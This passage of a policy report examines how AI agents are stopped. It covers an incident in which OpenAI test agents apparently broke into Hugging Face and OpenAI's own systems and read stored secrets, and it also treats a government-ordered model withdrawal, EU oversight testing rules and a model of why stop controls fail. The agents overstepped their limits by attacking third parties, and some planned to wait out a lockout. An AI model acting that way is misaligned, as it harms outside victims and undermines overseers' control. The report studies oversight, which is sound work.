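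The timeline draws mainly on OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and decide not to stop the run. |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service. It rebuilds the service and resumes its cyber tests. |
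| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's servers disclose internal data to the agents for the first time. |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment. |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The last recovered action takes place, after Hugging Face has cut off access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
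| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives a new alert. It begins stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies establish the link. |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible. |

The decision of 27 June drew the most attention when the technical report came out, as in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's staff had an alert, had identified the run and could have stopped it. They may have hesitated because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so a real breach looks like a good result. However, stopping that run would probably not have prevented the attack, which came from runs that OpenAI began launching on 7 July. OpenAI would also have had to investigate what the agents were doing together. OpenAI reports that even after the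 outage, the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board.

Several layers of Hugging Face's security software also produced alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. About 58 hours passed between the first disclosure of internal data and the last recovered action. The daily counts in noze's timeline total 17,613 actions, including the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. Only 1,130 of these (6%) fall on 13 July, the day of the lockout. The attack had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a serious alert would now page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

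It is unclear what ended the attack. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting the activity on its own systems and stopping it. But Wijk and colleagues found that activity had already fallen sharply. All eleven agents they identified as the main coordinators had stopped by early on 12 July. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them, because so many stopped at once, but they don't know what it was. If it was an accident, much of the attack ended by chance before Hugging Face stopped the rest.

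Hugging Face also couldn't stop the agents, because they ran on OpenAI's computers. It could lock them out by revoking its own credentials and asking the cloud company Modal to close off a machine they were using, but some agents that lost access planned to wait until the service recovered.

Only OpenAI could halt the agents, and for a week after the lockout neither company knew that OpenAI needed to. Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that it could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model or one that anyone can download. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) imagines the same attack by a Chinese company's model and predicts an international crisis. A week of uncertainty could itself be dangerous in that situation, because the victim would have to guess whom to ask to stop the attack.

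The delay harmed OpenAI too. On 19 July, agents were breaking into the company's own infrastructure, and staff took 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert to begin stopping the runs. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials. They also solved one of the test's challenges three minutes before the first halts.

Shutting down every workload in the main model's family took longer still. OpenAI's staff had reported this done by 23 July, but on 29 July they found another version and shut that down too. Stopping a model completely is hard without a reliable list of where it is running. When OpenAI published its report in August, it was still developing tools to find and halt tests across the company, and working on a way to end them automatically if paged staff don't respond. It announced Control Room, the halt system described earlier, in November.

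OpenAI also says that its newer monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but staff did receive an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing doubtful activity addresses that problem more directly than an earlier alarm would.

Most of what is known about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or response. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The case is also not evidence that agents resist shutdown, because the known halts worked by revoking credentials and ending runs, which didn't require the agents' cooperation.

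### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government covering two models it had released about a week earlier. Fable 5 was available to the public, and the more powerful Mythos 5 to selected organisations. The order required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specifics of the security concern. The company disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

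The government had the legal power to order a halt, and Anthropic had the technical means to carry it out. But neither could limit it to the foreign nationals the order covered, because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, as ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off Americans abroad and missed foreign nationals in the United States.

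Business customers made the problem harder because a company may use one account to build the model into tools for all its employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that such a company could itself break export rules if foreign employees used the model indirectly, or if its systems sent requests automatically. Checking account holders' nationality would therefore not have been enough either. Some customers may also have had agents running that Friday evening, which would have lost their model mid-task.

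Access came back in stages. In late June, the government let US organisations it considered trustworthy use Mythos 5. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, according to GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services was still to follow, and Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

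The more powerful model came back first, probably because its customers were a short list of known organisations, which officials could approve one by one. Fable 5 was open to the public, so a partial return would have had the same problem as a partial halt.

ITPro reported that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to its models in return for an end to the restrictions. The letter left out details that outsiders would need to judge whether the withdrawal prevented any harm. But the case showed that an official can take a leading model out of service within hours, and the bills that followed proposed conditions for using that power.

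### Comparing the four stops

| Case | Who triggered the stop | How long it took | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | The owner | More than three minutes from her first question | It worked only at the computer |
| Copied display name | An impostor | One private conversation | Anyone using the owner's name could trigger it |
| Hugging Face | The victim, then OpenAI | About 58 hours at Hugging Face; over five and a half hours at OpenAI from the July alert | The victim could protect only its own systems, and OpenAI acted late |
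| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government, through Anthropic | Announced the same day | It cut off every customer |

Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. If OpenClaw had obeyed every "stop" sent from a phone, Yue would have saved some of her email, but an impostor could also have halted someone else's agent more easily. That risk is acceptable for an easily reversed pause, but not for an order that takes a model away from every customer for weeks.

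Both companies lacked information they needed to stop exactly what they intended to. OpenAI missed a version of its model because it didn't know everywhere the model was running, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it didn't know who its users were. There is no time to collect such information in an emergency, so how precisely a company can stop something depends on the records it already keeps. Such records are not always worth having, however. Listing running models takes little effort and harms nobody, but checking every user's citizenship would be intrusive, and many people would reasonably refuse.

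Four cases cannot show how common these problems are. Yue's story spread partly because it is embarrassing for an alignment director to lose control of her own agent, and both the news and the incident database leave out most stops that worked. A single failed stop could occur whether one in ten stops fails or one in 100,000. Customers had used Fable 5 for only about a week before it was withdrawn, so its withdrawal is a weak guide to the effects of withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had depended on for a year.

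One success by the impostor was enough to show that a copied name could work. Researchers would have to repeat Yue's case many times, on copies of a large inbox, to measure how often a typed stop fails. They would send the same messages at different points and record when the program received each one, when the model read it and when the deletions ended. The test would also settle whether her messages were stuck in a queue.

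## How compliance is checked and what the checks miss

Somebody had a way to stop the system in all four of these cases, so an inspector who asked only whether a stop control existed would have found no fault. The inspector would have had to watch someone try to stop Summer Yue's agent from her phone to learn that she couldn't. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible checks for compliance with the EU's human oversight rules, from checklists to tests with people.

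### Checklists and tests with people

An auditor can turn Article 14 of the AI Act into a checklist. Langer and colleagues give as example items that the overseer has had adequate training, knows about the tendency to overtrust AI, and has a stop button. Such checklists take few resources, and auditors already use them for other software. But an auditor can tick every item without learning whether the oversight works. One could also keep adding items, such as a skill the overseer needs or the maximum length of a shift, with no clear point at which to stop. It is unclear how often to repeat the check, or whether a reported failure should trigger a new one.

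In a test with people, overseers watch the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and correct the errors. This gives direct evidence of how well oversight works and lets a company compare two designs, but it requires staff who know how to run experiments. A result from a hospital may not apply to a bank, or even to the same hospital after a software update.

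The number of participants needed adds to the cost. If 20 overseers take the test and all halt the system in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that at least 95% of overseers would succeed, a company would need to test 59 people without a single failure. To show this separately for trained staff, untrained staff and blind users, it would need 177 people.

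Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by testing with people when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. The stop button at Davis station would have passed, so no test would have followed. It would be better to decide whether to test based on how much harm a failed stop could do.

Some oversight duties are hard to test because people disagree on the right answer. Fairness, for instance, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Stop controls are easier to test because the tester introduces the fault, knows when it began and can see whether the system halted.

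There is also a legal argument for testing. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will just notify overseers about automation bias and treat that as compliance. They argue that this is not enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so someone has to assess whether the measures worked. They expect courts examining a failure to rely mainly on experts who review the records, since re-enacting the oversight as an experiment would probably cost too much. For example, timestamps showing that a loan officer approved each file within four seconds would suggest that she had not read them.

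### The Spanish supervisor's 32 documents

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has written a non-binding guide to Article 14 for providers and deployers. It lists 32 documents that can help them demonstrate compliance. Nineteen are manuals, and the other 13 set out requirements, governance arrangements and the system's level of autonomy. Only the last document concerns interruption. It is a manual describing how the deployer can interrupt the system.

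AESIA recommends one test with people. In a "forced error" mode, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, such as an inappropriate insulin dose, and the doctor has to notice the error and enter the correct dose. This would be a good test of automation bias, but the 32 documents include only a description of the mode and not the results, so a provider could have all 32 even if every doctor had accepted the wrong dose. The mode also tests only whether the doctor can override an output, not whether she can halt the system.

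AESIA wants every high-risk system to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a plan for restoring the process the system supports. It quotes the Act's phrase "safe state" but does not explain it. An explanation is necessary for systems such as an insulin pump, one of AESIA's own examples. Either a wrong dose or a lack of insulin can harm a patient, so the manual has to cover what happens to the treatment after someone deactivates the system.

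### The unfinished European standard

AESIA wrote its guide as a stopgap until Europe has a harmonised technical standard. Once the European Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research centre, expects the oversight standard to set criteria for testing whether oversight measures work, involving people where necessary. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) also calls for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". It gave the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC until 31 August 2025 to draft the standards.

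They missed that deadline. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, still lists the oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, as under development. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft for comment on 7 August 2026 and closed the consultation on 7 October. The contents page in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has headings for reaction time, overload, cases where a human cannot technically intervene in real time, and the transition to a safe state. Only automation bias has its own heading on testing. Unless the final standard also requires tests of the halt, providers may test whether overseers trust the system too much without testing whether they can stop it.

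The standard could be finished fairly quickly, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that they can skip the formal vote if the consultation goes well. But if they skip the vote, they will leave the comments they receive to the next version. For instance, if a disability organisation objected that the draft did not require tests with blind overseers, the first version might not change.

Work on standards for management procedures has moved faster. The first standard that CEN and CENELEC published for the Act covers providers' quality management, according to their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. A provider can therefore follow an officially recognised standard for its management procedures, but not yet for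 its stop control. The international draft in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) will not change this, because it offers guidance, and JRC points out that guidance alone cannot give companies the legal presumption.

### Can people do what the policies expect?

Better tests would not help much if people were unable to oversee these systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may disagree with the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the vast majority of the evidence shows that people fail to provide the protection against errors, bias and inflexibility that such policies promise.

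His second objection is that the policies make faulty systems look legitimate. An agency that buys an unreliable risk score can answer its critics by pointing to the official who reviews each case. This creates a false sense of security and reduces the pressure on the vendor and the policymakers to account for the harm.

Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency from critics, who now usually have to show that oversight failed.

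Sterz and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that oversight is effective when the overseer has enough power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. In a workplace, that means authority to halt the system, an informative display, enough time and rest, and no penalty for stopping the system for a good reason.

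The experiments with permission prompts give both sides some support. Better displays more than halved approvals of unsafe requests, so conditions matter, but people still approved about a quarter of those requests. The two sides mainly disagree about whether ordinary workplaces will provide the right conditions. Green's proposal could allow for workplaces that do, since an agency could use test results as its evidence. The proposal is harder to apply to private companies, which don't normally need public approval for their software, but a regulator could still require the same evidence from them.

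### Blame without control

An overseer who cannot control a system may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. AESIA's guide could put people in this position because it places final responsibility for a prediction or decision on the people who interact with the system, even though they may have had no say in its design or in their own workload.

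Suppose a bank's credit system starts refusing everyone from one town, and the overseer presses "stop" as soon as she notices. The button halts new assessments, but 200 refusals already in the queue still go out. The bank has on file her signed training record and a manual describing the button. These documents help the bank show that it complied, and they make the failure look like her fault.

Sterz and colleagues argue that someone without enough power over a system, or enough knowledge of it, is not morally responsible for the result, so on their account it would be a mistake to blame her. A performance test could give her evidence that the design was mainly at fault, if most trained colleagues also failed to stop the refusals in the same scenario.

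### What a stop test would measure

There appears to be no agreed performance test for stopping an AI agent. The failures described in earlier sections suggest five measures.

| Measure | How to test it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | Introduce a fault without warning and time it until the last harmful action | Starting the clock when someone presses the button |
| Share of running parts halted | List every process, scheduled job and working credential beforehand, then check each one | Treating all parts as equally dangerous |
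| Success by untrained and disabled users | Recruit people who would really be nearby, with their own assistive technology | Reporting only an average |
| False stops | Include sessions in which nothing goes wrong | Rewarding people who stop the system at every doubt |
| Safe restart | Resume the task and look for lost or duplicated work | Ending the test once the system halts |

The percentage of an agent's parts that a control halts can be misleading. Suppose an agent consists of a model session, a script, three scheduled emails and two queued payments. A control that halts everything except the payments stops five of the seven parts, or 71%, but both payments still go through. A test report should therefore name the parts that kept running.

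An overall success rate can hide poor results for a small group of users. If 88 of 90 sighted users stop the agent in time but only two of ten blind users do, the overall rate is 90%, while the rate among blind users is 20%.

### How four fairly good steps produce a poor control

A stop succeeds only if several things go right in turn. Suppose that someone notices a problem with probability 0.8. If she notices it, she judges it serious enough to act with probability 0.7. She then reaches the control in time with probability 0.6, and the halt is complete with probability 0.9. The chance that the whole sequence succeeds is

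0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.3024

In this example, the control works about 30% of the time. An auditor with a checklist would still pass it, because the company has a monitoring display, a training course, a stop button and a halt function. The probabilities are invented, but multiplying them is valid for any values, as long as each is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did.

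The same example shows why a test has to start early in the sequence. If an engineer presses the button in a demonstration, the test covers only the last step and gives a success rate of 90%. If the tester tells a participant to stop the system, the test covers the last two steps and gives 54%. The test gives the 30% rate only if the participant has to notice the fault unprompted.

Making the halt itself perfect would raise the overall success rate only from 30% to 34%, whereas moving the button so that people reached it in time in 90% of cases would raise it to 45%. For the whole sequence to succeed 90% of the time, each of the four steps would have to succeed about 97% of the time.

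A second overseer would help if the two acted independently. One person presses the button in time with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336, so at least one of two would do so with probability 1 − 0.664² ≈ 0.56. Multiplying by 0.9, the probability that the system then halts, gives about 50%. But two people looking at the same uninformative screen will often miss the same fault, and each may leave it to the other to act.

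### Who should run the tests

For most of the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance. It knows the system best and can easily test whether every part halts. But it also has a commercial interest in a good result, and it can't reproduce each deployer's staffing and workload. A deployer can test its own staff under real conditions but may not be able to see the parts that run on the provider's servers.

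An independent verifier has less reason to choose an easy test and could compare products using the same method. California's executive order asked state agencies to consider ongoing independent verification of kill switches. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop must be based. He also reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Amodei's proposal concerns the pace of AI development, but evaluators with such access could also test stop controls.

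It is hard to keep a verifier independent if the company chooses and pays it, because the company can replace a strict one. A regulator could assign verifiers and collect their fees from companies, but there may be too few people who understand both the most capable models and experiments with human participants. Verifiers would also learn how to halt a system and which parts keep running afterward, which would be useful to an attacker. They could publish success rates and give the technical details only to the company and the regulator.

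Testing shutdown by halting a hospital's live system could harm patients, but a copy may lack the connections that make the real system hard to stop. A verifier could test the complete halt on a copy and introduce only harmless faults into the live system. Any result would also soon go out of date. If a provider passed in March and replaced its model in May, a customer in June would need to know whether anyone had repeated the test.
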